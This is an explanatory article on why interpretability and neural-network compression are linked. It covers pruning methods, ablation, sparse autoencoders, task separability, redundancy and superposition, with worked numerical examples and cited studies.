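# Why interpretability and network compression are linked: disentangled representations as a goal for both

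## Units, pruning and disentangled representations

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Network compression turns large networks into smaller ones that need less memory, energy or time to run. Both fields can use disentangled representations, in which separate parts of a network, or groups of parts, carry separate concepts or tasks. If a language model used one set of neurons for arithmetic and another for French, a researcher could study the arithmetic neurons alone, and an engineer who did not need French could delete the French neurons.

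That picture raises two questions that are easy to confuse, though a yes to one would not settle the other. The first is whether networks with well-separated tasks are easier to prune (cut down). The second is whether pruned networks are easier to understand.

### Units, weights and activations

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Take a layer with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three neurons. Each neuron multiplies every input by a fixed number, called a weight, and adds up the products. If the total is negative, the neuron outputs zero instead, a rule known as ReLU. (Most neurons also add a constant, the bias, which the example omits.)

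| Neuron | Computation | Output for inputs (10, 1) | Output for inputs (1, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ReLU(0.5x₁ + 2x₂) | 7 | 20.5 |
| B | ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂) | 7 | 0 |
| C | ReLU(−x₁ + 0.5x₂) | 0 | 4 |

Training sets the six weights, which then stay fixed, while the outputs, called activations, change with the input. A unit is one number that a network computes for each input, usually the output of one neuron. The convolutional filters in image networks, small sets of weights applied at every position in the picture, also count as units. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of interpretability methods, that much of the literature uses "neuron" for both. A dense model is one in which nearly all weights are nonzero, as in this layer.

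### Pruning

Pruning means deleting weights or whole units from a trained network. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero. Structured pruning removes whole units or larger blocks, which leaves smaller matrices that ordinary hardware can process faster. The scattered zeros left by unstructured pruning usually save time only with special software. The difference also matters for interpretability, because a network can lose half its weights and still have every unit left to explain.

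The simplest way to choose what to prune is by magnitude, deleting the weights closest to zero. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, ranks this among the most effective schemes. It also describes a version that removes whole filters, choosing those with the smallest sum of absolute weights. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015), Han, Tran and colleagues trained image classifiers, deleted every connection whose weight magnitude was below a threshold, and retrained the rest. This cut the classifier AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy.

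Magnitude ignores what flows through a weight. In neuron A the smaller weight is 0.5, so magnitude pruning deletes it. On the input (10, 1), however, that weight contributes 5 of the neuron's output of 7, and deleting it leaves 2. Deleting the larger weight leaves 5, a much smaller change. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, use a two-input neuron like this one to motivate their method, Wanda. The problem is acute in large language models, where a few activations are about 100 times larger than the typical one. Wanda gives the weight from input j to output i the score

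S_ij = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖₂

where W_ij is the weight and ‖X_j‖₂ is the square root of the summed squares of input j over a small sample of text, the calibration data. Within each output neuron the method then deletes the lowest-scoring share of incoming weights. If typical inputs to the small layer resemble (10, 1), Wanda at 50% keeps only the weight on x₁ in all three neurons. Nothing in the layer now reads x₂, so if no other part of the network does, the unit that computes it can go too. Han and colleagues removed neurons on the same ground, once they had no incoming or no outgoing connections left.

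Sun and colleagues removed half the weights from LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, using either magnitude pruning or Wanda. They then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 5.68 for the unpruned model, 17.29 after magnitude pruning and 7.26 after pruning with Wanda. Part of Wanda's advantage came from comparing weights within each output neuron, since perplexity was 7.95 when Wanda ranked weights across the whole layer.

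Engineers usually finetune a pruned model, training it a little further. The remaining weights were learned alongside the deleted ones, and more training lets them adjust to the loss. Han and colleagues could remove about eight-ninths of AlexNet's connections without losing accuracy when they finetuned, but only about half when they didn't. Wanda is meant to work without retraining, yet finetuning a LLaMA-7B with half its weights removed, while keeping the deleted weights at zero, still raised its average accuracy on seven tests from 54.2% to 58.2%, close to the dense model's 60.0%.

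A pruned model may still have the knowledge that finetuning appears to restore. In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) pruned whole attention heads and neuron channels from a Llama model with eight billion weights. With 30% removed, the model's instruction-following score fell from 0.74 to 0.41, while its knowledge and reasoning scores declined more gradually. They suspect that much of the damage on other tests comes from the model failing to answer in the expected form, or at all. A pruned model that fails an arithmetic test may therefore still be able to do arithmetic, which makes it harder to find where a model performs a task by deleting parts of it and measuring the change in score.

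### Ablation, circuits and sparse autoencoders

Ablation switches a unit off to see what depends on it. Zero ablation sets the unit's activation to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs, which is 13.75 for neuron A in the table. Mean ablation is often less disruptive, because later layers may never normally receive a zero from that unit. Räuker and colleagues note that if a neuron were an image classifier's only dog detector, ablating it should make the classifier worse at recognizing dogs. They add that the effect can vary with which other neurons are off at the time.

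Ablation can also be used to choose which units to prune. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) ablate each unit in turn, record how much the network's average error on a chosen dataset changes, and delete the units with the smallest changes first. When a network is too large to test every unit this way, they estimate the change from gradients, the slopes of the error with respect to the weights.

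A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, such as dog snouts and window blinds. A label such as "snout detector" is therefore incomplete, and ablating the neuron disturbs both uses. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in activation space.

A circuit is a small set of units and connections that reproduces a network's behaviour on one task when everything else is ablated. Researchers find circuits by repeated ablation or by training a mask over the weights. A circuit's faithfulness is the degree to which it computes its answers the way the whole network does. This is a stricter test than whether it gives the same answers.

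A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations of the original as a few active features out of a large learned dictionary. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard form. From a list of d activations x, an encoder computes a longer list of n features, h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), and a decoder rebuilds the original as x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec. Training minimises

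‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The left-hand term penalises errors in the copy. The other penalises the total activity of the features, so that most stay at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers hope that each feature will represent a single concept, unlike the individual neurons, but the dictionary may not include a particular concept of interest.

### Three meanings of "disentangled"

The oldest of the three is about the factors that produce the data. Light sources, object shapes and surface materials combine to produce an image, and *Representation Learning* (2012) proposed that a good internal representation should separate these factors. *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (Whitney, 2016) gives the example of indoor video, where flipping the light switch changes every pixel but only one number in a disentangled representation.

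Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, describe the same intuition, that a change in one underlying factor should change one factor of the code, and note that no formal definition was widely accepted. They also proved that a learner cannot identify the disentangled version from unlabelled data without assumptions built into the model and the data. For example, suppose two independent factors both follow a bell curve of the same width. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new independent bell-curve factors, each a blend of the old ones, that account for exactly the same images. The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors with a smooth enough distribution.

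The true factors also need not be ones that people recognise. In another of Whitney's examples, the best single variable for predicting share prices might combine public opinion, consumer confidence and the odds of an interest rate rise, and be harder to interpret than a separate number for each.

Interpretability researchers more often use "disentangled" to mean that single units match human concepts. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured this in *Network Dissection*, using images in which people had labelled objects, parts, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they compared the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5% with the regions labelled for each concept. A unit counted as a detector if the overlap exceeded 4% of the combined area, a lenient threshold. They then rotated one layer's activations, replacing each unit with a random blend of all the units,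 and the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The layer could still support the same classifications, since the next layer can undo the rotation. Disentanglement in this sense therefore depends on the individual units as well as on the information the layer holds.

Recent work uses "disentangle" in much the same way. Cirillo and colleagues use "disentanglement" for converting polysemantic signals into single-concept ones, and *DUNE* (2026) applies the word to splitting polysemantic neurons into more coherent subunits.

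In the remaining sense of "disentangled", tasks are separable when they rely on sets of units with little or no overlap, so that an engineer can remove one task without harming another. Michaud and colleagues observe that turning a broad network into a narrow one would be trivial if different neurons held the circuitry for different subtasks. They call subtasks "entangled" when pruning for one fails to get rid of the other. Whitney's thesis moves to this meaning halfway through. The goal in its chapter on vision is to have units that match lighting and pose, while the chapter on computation aims to reserve parts of the network for particular tasks, so that training on one does not erase the rest.

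The argument for linking interpretability to compression depends on separable tasks, but much of the evidence offered for it is about units and concepts. Räuker and colleagues write that compression and the interpretability of neurons are linked, and they cite work on how readable individual neurons are. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019) tests the effect of pruning by counting units that match labelled concepts.

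Such counts are only indirect evidence of whether tasks can be separated. A unit that detects only wheels may help the network recognize both cars and bicycles, so deleting it would harm both tasks. Conversely, two tasks could use entirely different neurons even if every one of those neurons was polysemantic. Network dissection also does not reveal whether removing a unit would affect how the network handles the concept that the unit matches, an objection raised in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023).

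A network can be tested for task groups in two ways. Weight modularity measures how cleanly the graph of the network's weights splits into groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. Functional specialisation measures how much different groups of units serve different tasks, regardless of the weight graph's structure.

### Two kinds of sparsity, two kinds of compression

Weight sparsity is the share of a network's weights that are zero, and activation sparsity is the share of units that are inactive on a given input. The small layer has no zero weights, yet one neuron in three is inactive on each input, and a different one each time. *ActTail* (2026) notes that pruning imposes one fixed pattern on all inputs, whereas activation sparsity depends on the input.

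The share of weights that survive pruning can differ widely from the share of activations that are nonzero in the same network. In Han and colleagues' pruned AlexNet, the first fully connected layer kept 9% of its weights, while 36% of its activations were nonzero on average. The last layer kept 25% of its weights, and all of its activations were nonzero.

Modern language models rarely produce activations of exactly zero, because their activation functions are smoother than ReLU. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) therefore set the smallest activations to zero and looked for the largest share they could drop while keeping at least 99% of the model's performance. That share tended to rise with model size and varied considerably between tasks. But high activation sparsity does not make tasks separable,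 because a network could have 90% of its units inactive on any one input and still use all of its units for every task across many inputs.

General compression keeps everything a network can do, while task-specific compression keeps only some abilities. *Prune Once* (2026), which works on models that handle images and text together, describes general compression as pruning without task-specific samples or labels, so that the pruned model can still be used for retrieval, classification and generation. *Carve VFM* (2026) is task-specific. It starts from a general vision model and, within a limit on the number of weights, looks for the most accurate specialist for one narrow task, such as telling cars apart. Michaud and colleagues have a similar aim for language models, since a coding assistant carries a lot of knowledge that it doesn't need for coding.

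The same scoring rule can be used for general or task-specific pruning. If an ablation score is computed on a broad mixture of text, units that matter to the model as a whole score higher, whereas if it is computed only on program code, units that matter to coding do. Separating tasks into different neurons would help mainly with task-specific pruning. An engineer who wants to keep every skill gains little from knowing which neurons support which skill, unless some neurons support none.

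## Why separable tasks would make a network easier to read and to prune

Separating a network's tasks and shrinking the network can each happen without the other. The argument that separable tasks help both researchers and engineers is therefore distinct from the claim, often made alongside it, that a smaller network is easier to understand even if its tasks remain mixed.

### Where the argument comes from

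The idea that people understand a model best in self-contained parts predates its use in pruning. *NeurCAM* (2024), a paper on interpretable clustering, takes its requirements from a 2019 framework by Murdoch and colleagues. A model is modular if a user can interpret a meaningful portion of its prediction-making independently of the rest. It is sparse if limiting its nonzero parameters also limits what the user must analyse. According to the paper, a model often needs both properties before a person can reproduce its predictions by hand.

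Whitney's 2016 thesis applies similar thinking to whole neural networks. Whitney wants a representation to be disentangled, interpretable, reusable and compact, as well as good enough for its task, and assesses AlexNet by these criteria. AlexNet is very accurate, but its only clear division is into layers, and it runs its entire computation for every picture. Whitney would prefer one module that determines whether a scene is indoors or outdoors, and a separate object classifier for each case. People could understand the first module immediately and reuse it for other tasks. The classifiers would also be easier to interpret, because an out-of-place label, such as "gorilla" in the indoor classifier, would stand out.

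Even in this early version of the argument, compactness is a separate item on the list, because disentangling a representation does not by itself make it small. Whitney imagines a weather model that represents the world in enough detail to include every butterfly. A butterfly's variable could be disentangled, easy to interpret, useful in another system and even slightly helpful to the forecast, and still not be worth including.

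The practical problem in the thesis is that a network that can do several tasks gradually forgets the others when it trains further on only one. This happens because every weight receives adjustments of similar size whichever task is in training, so the network overwrites what the other tasks needed. Whitney calls for "a clear separation of concerns", so that elements that serve one task could change quickly while those that serve many would change slowly. The same reasoning applies to pruning, since a weight can be safely deleted if it is safe to overwrite.

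To test the idea, Whitney built a network with a controller and a set of small function layers. It had to learn eight operations on short lists of numbers, such as swapping the two halves or adding one to every entry. The controller gives each function layer a share of the output, and the shares add up to one. During training, Whitney added noise to the shares, raised them to a steadily growing power and rescaled them. At a power of 100, shares of 0.49 and 0.51 become 0.018 and 0.982. An even split from the controller therefore produces erratic results, and training pushes the controller towards using one layer per operation.

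After further training on one operation, the network trained with this method had forgotten almost nothing of the other seven, while an ordinary network got worse at them. Separation protected the network's memory, but it was not the reason the network had only 2,176 parameters against the ordinary network's 13,013. The same architecture, trained without the noise and the growing power, could produce the same outputs with its functions thoroughly mixed. The controller also received the operation's number with each input, so the network did not have to learn to identify the tasks.

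Compression researchers also complain about tangled tasks. In *DiSparse*, Sun, Hassani and colleagues (2022) study vision networks that perform several tasks at once, such as labelling the objects in a street scene and estimating their distance. They write that ordinary pruning fails on the layers these tasks share, because a weight that hardly matters for one task can be crucial for another.

### Compression as a guide to interpretation, and the reverse

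Räuker and colleagues write in their survey that compression can guide interpretations and interpretations can guide compression. They start from "frivolous" neurons, which the network could do without. These neurons can mislead anyone trying to interpret the network. A researcher might work out what a neuron responds to even though its output changes nothing downstream, or might ablate a neuron, see no effect and miss what it does because another neuron supplies the same information. Compressing the network first would remove some of these neurons. The survey similarly warns that many attention heads in language models can be pruned and may not be worth interpreting.

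*Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression* (2017) was an early attempt to learn about a network by pruning it. The method ranks each filter by how far accuracy falls without it, removes the least important filters step by step, and then examines the removed filters. Of the first 20 filters removed from AlexNet's first layer, 17 were selective for colour, as were 14 of the first 20 from its second layer. The paper concludes that filters selective for shape matter more for recognising objects. A companion paper, *Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks Based on Greedy Filter Pruning* (2017), describes the work as the first reported result connecting compression with the interpretability of convolutional networks. The result gives evidence of what AlexNet relies on, but doesn't establish whether the surviving filters are easier to read.

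Interpretation can also guide compression. In *Pruning by explaining*, Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2021) choose which weights or filters to keep by using relevance scores from explainable AI, the study of why a model gives a particular output. In *Exploiting Kernel Sparsity and Entropy for Interpretable CNN Compression*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2018) start with feature maps, the grids of activations that each filter produces across an image. They consider a map important if its most active region is large and covers informative parts of the image. Because computing this over a whole dataset is slow, they estimate it from the total size and variety of the weights applied to the map. They then merge similar groups of weights, using fewer groups for less important maps. This made the image classifier ResNet-50 2.9 times smaller, while its top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among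 its five best guesses) fell by 0.35 percentage points.

Li and colleagues did not measure whether the neurons left after compression were more interpretable, although Räuker and colleagues cite their paper for that finding. They report size, speed and accuracy, and use interpretation only to decide what to compress. One of their illustrations suggests that compression and interpretability may conflict. For a photograph of a bird, the feature maps with low scores contained little information about the bird, while those with scores close to 1 contained both the bird and the background. A rule that favours maps with more information may therefore keep mixed ones.

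*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) offers a newer, more careful theoretical link between interpretability and compressing a model's structure. It treats an explanation as a way of splitting a model into parts and giving each part a meaning, where both the split and the meanings must agree with the model's observed behaviour. It judges explanations by faithfulness and complexity, and derives a criterion under which compressing the model's structure guarantees a more concise explanation. The procedure restructures a model into simpler parts without changing its function. The guarantee does not automatically extend to ordinary pruning, which usually changes the function a little and can delete many weights while leaving the remaining units as mixed as before.

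### A layer of 120 neurons

Suppose a fully connected layer maps 120 neurons to another 120 and serves four tasks. It has 120 × 120 = 14,400 weights. If each task uses its own 30 inputs and 30 outputs, the weights between tasks are useless, and deleting them leaves four blocks of 30 × 30, or 3,600 weights. An engineer who wants only one task can keep 900 weights, a sixteenth of the original, and a researcher who wants to understand that task can examine the same 900. In general, K equal blocks contain 1/K of the original weights, and each block contains 1/K².

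In this case, separation helps even an engineer who wants to keep every task. The engineer can remove three quarters of the weights, but none of the neurons, because each neuron is useful for some task.

Real tasks usually have steps in common. Translating French and answering questions in French both require recognising French words. If all four tasks share a core of 20 neurons and each has 25 private ones, the layer again has 120 neurons. If each task connects all 45 of its neurons, it needs 45 × 45 = 2,025 weights. The whole layer then has 6,900 weights: 400 within the core, plus 1,000 per task between the core and the private neurons and 625 per task among the private neurons.

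To remove all overlap, an engineer could give each task its own copy of the core. That takes 180 neurons and 8,100 weights.

| Design | Neurons | Weights for four tasks | Weights for one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, every task uses everything | 120 | 14,400 | 14,400 |
| Four separate blocks | 120 | 3,600 | 900 |
| Shared core of 20, with 25 private neurons per task | 120 | 6,900 | 2,025 |
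| Separate copy of the core for each task | 180 | 8,100 | 2,025 |

The four separate blocks use the fewest weights, but they give each task only 30 neurons. If each task needs 45, the network takes 6,900 weights with a shared core and 8,100 without one. The additional 1,200 weights come from three extra copies of the core. For K tasks and a core of c neurons, the difference is (K − 1)c², so it grows quickly as the tasks share more neurons. With a core of 40 and 20 private neurons per task, sharing takes 9,600 weights and copying takes 14,400, as many as the original fully connected layer.

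Reuse is therefore a form of compression, because the network stores one copy of whatever several tasks need. Sun, Hassani and colleagues cite this as an advantage of multitask vision networks, where a shared backbone needs less storage and time than a separate network for each task. Pressure to make a network small will tend to favour such sharing, which a strict requirement for separable tasks rules out.

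A single extracted task needs 2,025 weights whether the core is shared or copied. Even when the core is shared, an engineer may be able to remove a task by deleting its 25 private neurons, which disables it and leaves the core in place for the others. In this wiring, however, the core's outputs also take input from every task's private neurons. If one task's private neurons are active while another task is running, deleting them changes what the core passes on. If the tasks can do without those connections, removing them would cut the layer to 4,900 weights and make it safer to edit.

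Copying does make the tasks independent, so an engineer could retrain one task's core without disturbing the other three. This is the protection against forgetting that Whitney wanted. A researcher could also explain each core neuron by its role in a single task.

But a neuron shared between tasks can still be easy to interpret. Whitney's example of a well-organised computation is a short program for the counting game FizzBuzz, in which one function tests whether a number is divisible by three. Other programs could call that function without making it harder to read, because it always performs the same operation. Similarly, a neuron that detects wheels for several tasks is easier to interpret than one that detects wheels for one task and French verbs for another, although both count equally as overlap.

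### Tasks as the dividing lines

The example assumed that the work divides into four tasks. People choose such divisions for their own purposes, and a network may organise its computation differently. FizzBuzz, for instance, could count as one task or as several smaller ones, divided by operation rather than by use.

*LLM Modularity*, an Alignment Forum post on separating abilities in language models, defines separability as the extent to which different parts of a system are separately and uniquely responsible for different tasks. It tests how separable general text is from code, and how separable code in general is from Python. Python is code, so the last two abilities could hardly use disjoint sets of neurons. At best, a model might have some neurons for programming in general and others specific to Python. The post places a model's components on a continuum from general to specific, which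 fits the layer with a shared core better than the four separate blocks.

The best way to divide a network may also change with depth. Sun, Hassani and colleagues compared the weights that different vision tasks needed and found a "watershed" layer at which the similarity between tasks dropped sharply. They took this to mean that the tasks gain nothing from sharing weights beyond that layer. Early layers might then be easier to understand by looking at the operations that tasks share, and later layers by looking at individual tasks.

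Findings on language models are mixed. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that disabling five of more than a thousand attention heads can make a model's mathematical ability collapse while its general knowledge and fluent writing survive. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* reports that skills form distinct clusters of modules but lack the highly localised specialisation of some biological systems.

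These results can both be true because a part can be essential to a task without being the only part the task uses. An engineer can remove an ability by finding something it needs that other abilities can do without, but keeping only that ability requires finding everything it depends on, including the parts it shares. *LLM Modularity* treats these as two different procedures, and they compress a network by very different amounts. Deleting five heads out of a thousand saves almost nothing. In the layer with a shared core, removing one task deletes 1,625 of the 6,900 weights, while keeping only one task deletes 4,875.

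### Neurons as the dividing lines

Tasks could also be separate without the separation being visible in individual neurons. If we rotate the four-block layer's activations, as Bau and colleagues did in their test, and let the next layer compensate, each task still has 30 directions in activation space that don't overlap with any other task's. But every neuron is now a mix of neurons from all four blocks and takes part in all four tasks, and almost none of the 14,400 weights that produce these activations are zero.

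Deleting neurons from this layer will damage every task. Grouping neurons by their connections would not help either, because the rotated layer has no such groups. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) measures how well networks divide into groups of this kind, in the hope that meaningful clusters will make networks easier for engineers to interpret. To recover the tasks here, someone would first have to describe the layer in units other than individual neurons. *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* (2026) does something similar for model merging, which combines several specialised models into one. It uses a sparse autoencoder to move each task's weight changes into a larger, sparser space where they interfere less.

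This weakens the argument about pruning more than the argument about interpretability. A researcher can study directions instead of neurons, but structured pruning removes whole neurons, so it can't use separation along rotated directions to shrink the network until an engineer rewrites the layer.

### Redundancy instead of separation

A network that prunes well does not necessarily have well-separated parts. In the fully connected layer, every task uses every neuron. If its 120 inputs are really 60 pairs of exact duplicates, and its 120 outputs are too, an engineer can merge each pair and leave 60 × 60 = 3,600 weights, the same number as in the layer with four separate blocks. But the tasks still share all of these weights, so keeping only one task requires all 3,600, instead of the 900 it would need in the layer with separate blocks.

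In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) distinguish two ways a unit can be unnecessary. A unit is prunable if deleting it does not significantly change the network's output. It is redundant if its activations are a weighted sum of those of other units in its layer, so an engineer can remove it and adjust the other units' outgoing weights to compensate.

They prove by construction that a network can have either kind without the other. Suppose a network outputs 2u, where u is the activation of a single unit.

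- Add a second unit that duplicates u and give it an outgoing weight of 0. The new unit is both prunable and redundant.
- Add instead a unit whose activity is unrelated to u, again with an outgoing weight of 0. It is prunable but not redundant.
- Duplicate u and give the two copies outgoing weights of 51 and −49. The output is still 2u, but deleting the second copy turns it into 51u. The copies are redundant, yet neither is prunable until someone merges them into one unit with a weight of 2.

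The last case also complicates interpretation. Ablating either copy has an enormous effect, so each looks vital, even though one unit could do the work of both.

Casper and colleagues then trained image classifiers of different widths, from a quarter to four times the standard number of units per layer. In nearly every case, doubling the width more than doubled both the number of prunable units and the number of redundant ones. The number of redundant units grew at that rate even in networks that had memorised images with random labels. Random labels contain no real categories for a network to separate, so the units must have become redundant for some other reason. Some ways of setting the initial weights produced more prunable units, while others produced more redundant ones.

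*Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) prunes networks based on redundancy alone. It scores units by how much they contribute to the dominant structure of their layer, regardless of which task they serve. In conventional networks, removing about half of the parameters preserved performance at classifying, reconstructing and segmenting images. In the language model BERT-base, deleting about 40% of the prunable units reduced the parameter count by 25–27%, and the model stayed competitive on several language tests.

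Removing surplus units does not necessarily make the remaining ones easier to interpret. Casper and colleagues generated images that strongly activate individual units in narrow and wide networks, then measured how much neighbouring pixels differed, assuming that smoother images are easier to interpret. Smoothness differed between narrow and wide networks, but the narrow ones did not consistently produce smoother images across layers. Smoothness is also a crude measure of interpretability, since a smooth image can still show a mixture of things. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* used a more direct measure, the number of concept detectors, and found that it did not rise with pruning.

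Redundancy can also hide the separation a researcher is looking for. *LLM Modularity* prunes in repeated steps because, once one part is removed, a "backup" part often takes over its task. An engineer who deletes the obvious arithmetic neurons may find that the model can still add. Some methods that encourage units to act independently make this worse. Dropout, for example, switches off random units during training so that neurons cannot depend too closely on one another. Räuker and colleagues describe it as a partial example of disentanglement, but one that increases redundancy.

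### Keeping one task or keeping them all

The fewer tasks the average neuron serves, the more neurons an engineer can delete when compressing a network for a single task. If every neuron in a layer of N neurons is useful to at least one of K tasks, and the average neuron serves m tasks, then the average task depends on N × m / K neurons. In the 120-neuron layer, that comes to 30 when the tasks are fully separate, 45 when they share the core (m = 1.5), and all 120 when every task uses every neuron.

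Overlap between tasks can be an advantage when a pruned network must still perform all of them. Sun, Hassani and colleagues' method scores each weight separately for each task and lists the weights each task would keep on its own. In the layers that tasks share, it then deletes only weights that are on none of the lists. Suppose each of four tasks would keep 10% of the weights. The pruned network keeps 10% of its weights if the lists are identical, and 40% if they have nothing in common. In the paper's experiments, the lists were strikingly similar, even before training. "Disentangled" in the paper's full title describes the scoring, which treats one task at a time, and the tasks can still share any number of weights.

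They also propose a majority vote for networks with three or more tasks, which deletes a weight if most of the tasks don't need it. In the layer with a shared core, that rule would keep the core and delete every private neuron, because only one of the four tasks uses each private neuron.

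## How a shortage of neurons mixes features together

The 120-neuron layer had enough neurons for everything its tasks needed, but real networks may not. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a dog's snout in a picture or a mention of a particular person in a text. A language model could use far more features than it has neurons, so it must either leave some out or let several share neurons. This sharing is the main theoretical reason to expect compression to work against disentanglement, because features have to share more when there are fewer neurons.

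Earlier interpretability papers had suggested that networks do this, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in networks small enough to understand completely. Their model squeezes a list of feature values x through a narrow layer and then tries to rebuild the list:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the narrow layer. To read a feature back, the model takes the dot product of h with that feature's column, adds a bias from b and applies the ReLU.

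### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a model has to represent snouts, wheels and bricks with two neurons, and each feature is either present (1) or absent (0). It can give each feature a direction, with the three directions 120 degrees apart. The two neurons have no ReLU, so their outputs can be negative.

| Feature | Output of neuron 1 | Output of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Snout | 1 | 0 |
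| Wheel | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Brick | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If a picture contains only a wheel, the neurons output −0.5 and 0.87. For each row of the table, the model multiplies these outputs by the row's entries and adds the products, which gives 1 for the wheel and −0.5 for both the snout and the brick. The ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, so the readout is exact. It is also exact for a snout or a brick alone.

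If a snout and a wheel appear together, the neurons' outputs are 0.5 and 0.87, and each feature's reading is 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features appear, they cancel out and every reading is 0.

These errors are rare if the features are rare. When each feature independently appears in 5% of pictures, two or more appear together in about 0.7% (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³). A model that gave the snout and the wheel a neuron each and ignored bricks would be wrong in 5% of pictures, with an average squared error of 0.05, compared with 0.004 for the model that shares neurons. But when each feature appears in half of all pictures, features appear together so often that sharing does worse, with an error of 0.56 against 0.5.

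In the model whose features share neurons, deleting neuron 2 makes wheels and bricks both produce −0.5, so no later layer can tell them apart. Deleting neuron 1 instead leaves wheels and bricks distinguishable, although each reads 0.75 instead of 1. But a snout then produces the same output as an empty picture. If each feature had its own neuron, deleting a neuron would remove one feature and leave the others unchanged.

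If an engineer no longer needs the model to represent bricks, there is no neuron just for bricks to delete. Deleting neuron 2 could still work, because snouts and wheels have opposite signs on neuron 1, and finetuning could restore the wheel feature to full strength. The pruned model would be half the size, but its only neuron would represent both snouts and wheels, which are unrelated.

### When sharing pays

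Elhage and colleagues explain the trade-off with a formula for a version of the model that has no ReLU. Its error is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and Wᵢ is its direction. The left-hand sum shrinks as the model represents more features. The other sum is interference, which grows when directions overlap. Without a ReLU, representing more features than there are neurons is never worthwhile. With one, negative overlaps like those in the triangle cost nothing as long as only one feature is present.

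"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a small model trained to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When every feature was usually present, the model gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it arranged all five in a pentagon. Another network had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Each neuron handled one feature when features were common, but the neurons became increasingly polysemantic as features became rarer.

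A shortage of neurons therefore leads to sharing only if features are rare enough. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, offer a way to measure sharing in networks whose features are unknown. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculate each learned feature's share pᵢ of the total activity. The number of effective features is

F = e^H, with H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

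Four equally active features count as 4 effective features, while four with activity shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% count as about 2.6. Dividing this effective count, F, by the number of neurons gives a score, ψ. If ψ is 1 or less, each effective feature could have its own neuron. If ψ is above 1, the features must overlap, which Bereska and colleagues describe as lossy compression.

They applied this to small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, squeezing their activations into progressively fewer dimensions. The reversal model started with 45 dimensions but had only about 12 effective features. Removing dimensions raised ψ from about 0.3 towards 1, but squeezing further made the model fail instead of pushing ψ above 1. This is probably because these tasks use the same features on most inputs, so overlapping features would constantly interfere. In networks like these, compression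 first removes spare dimensions and then destroys the model's ability to do the task, without an intermediate stage in which features share neurons.

Language has many more rare features. In an early layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, Bereska and colleagues found far more effective features than neurons. Their paper gives two counts, 5,600 and 10,000, which would be roughly 11 and 20 features per neuron. The counts also depend on how the autoencoder was set up, and the researchers recommend using the measure to compare networks rather than to count features.

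A shortage of neurons may affect common features less than rare ones. In the toy model of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the most important features had nearly perpendicular directions, while less important ones overlapped more. If trained language models follow this pattern, shrinking them would mainly make rare features harder to distinguish, and a test of average performance could easily miss this.

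Polysemantic neurons can also arise without a shortage of neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that perpendicular features produce them too if their directions are rotated away from the individual neurons, as in the rotated four-block layer. They therefore define superposition as overlapping feature directions from which a decoder can still read each feature accurately enough. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) cites an argument by Lecomte and colleagues that training can produce polysemantic neurons incidentally, even in networks with enough neurons for every feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, warns against inferring superposition from polysemantic neurons alone. When mixing has one of these other causes, a network could become easier to read without becoming larger.

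### Storing features and computing with them

The triangle only stores features. A useful layer also has to combine them into new ones, and in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove that this takes many more neurons. They study networks that perform many simple logical operations at once, such as checking whether two particular features are both present. If few features are active at a time, the number of features that n neurons can store grows exponentially with n, but the number they can compute is at most on the order of n²/log n.

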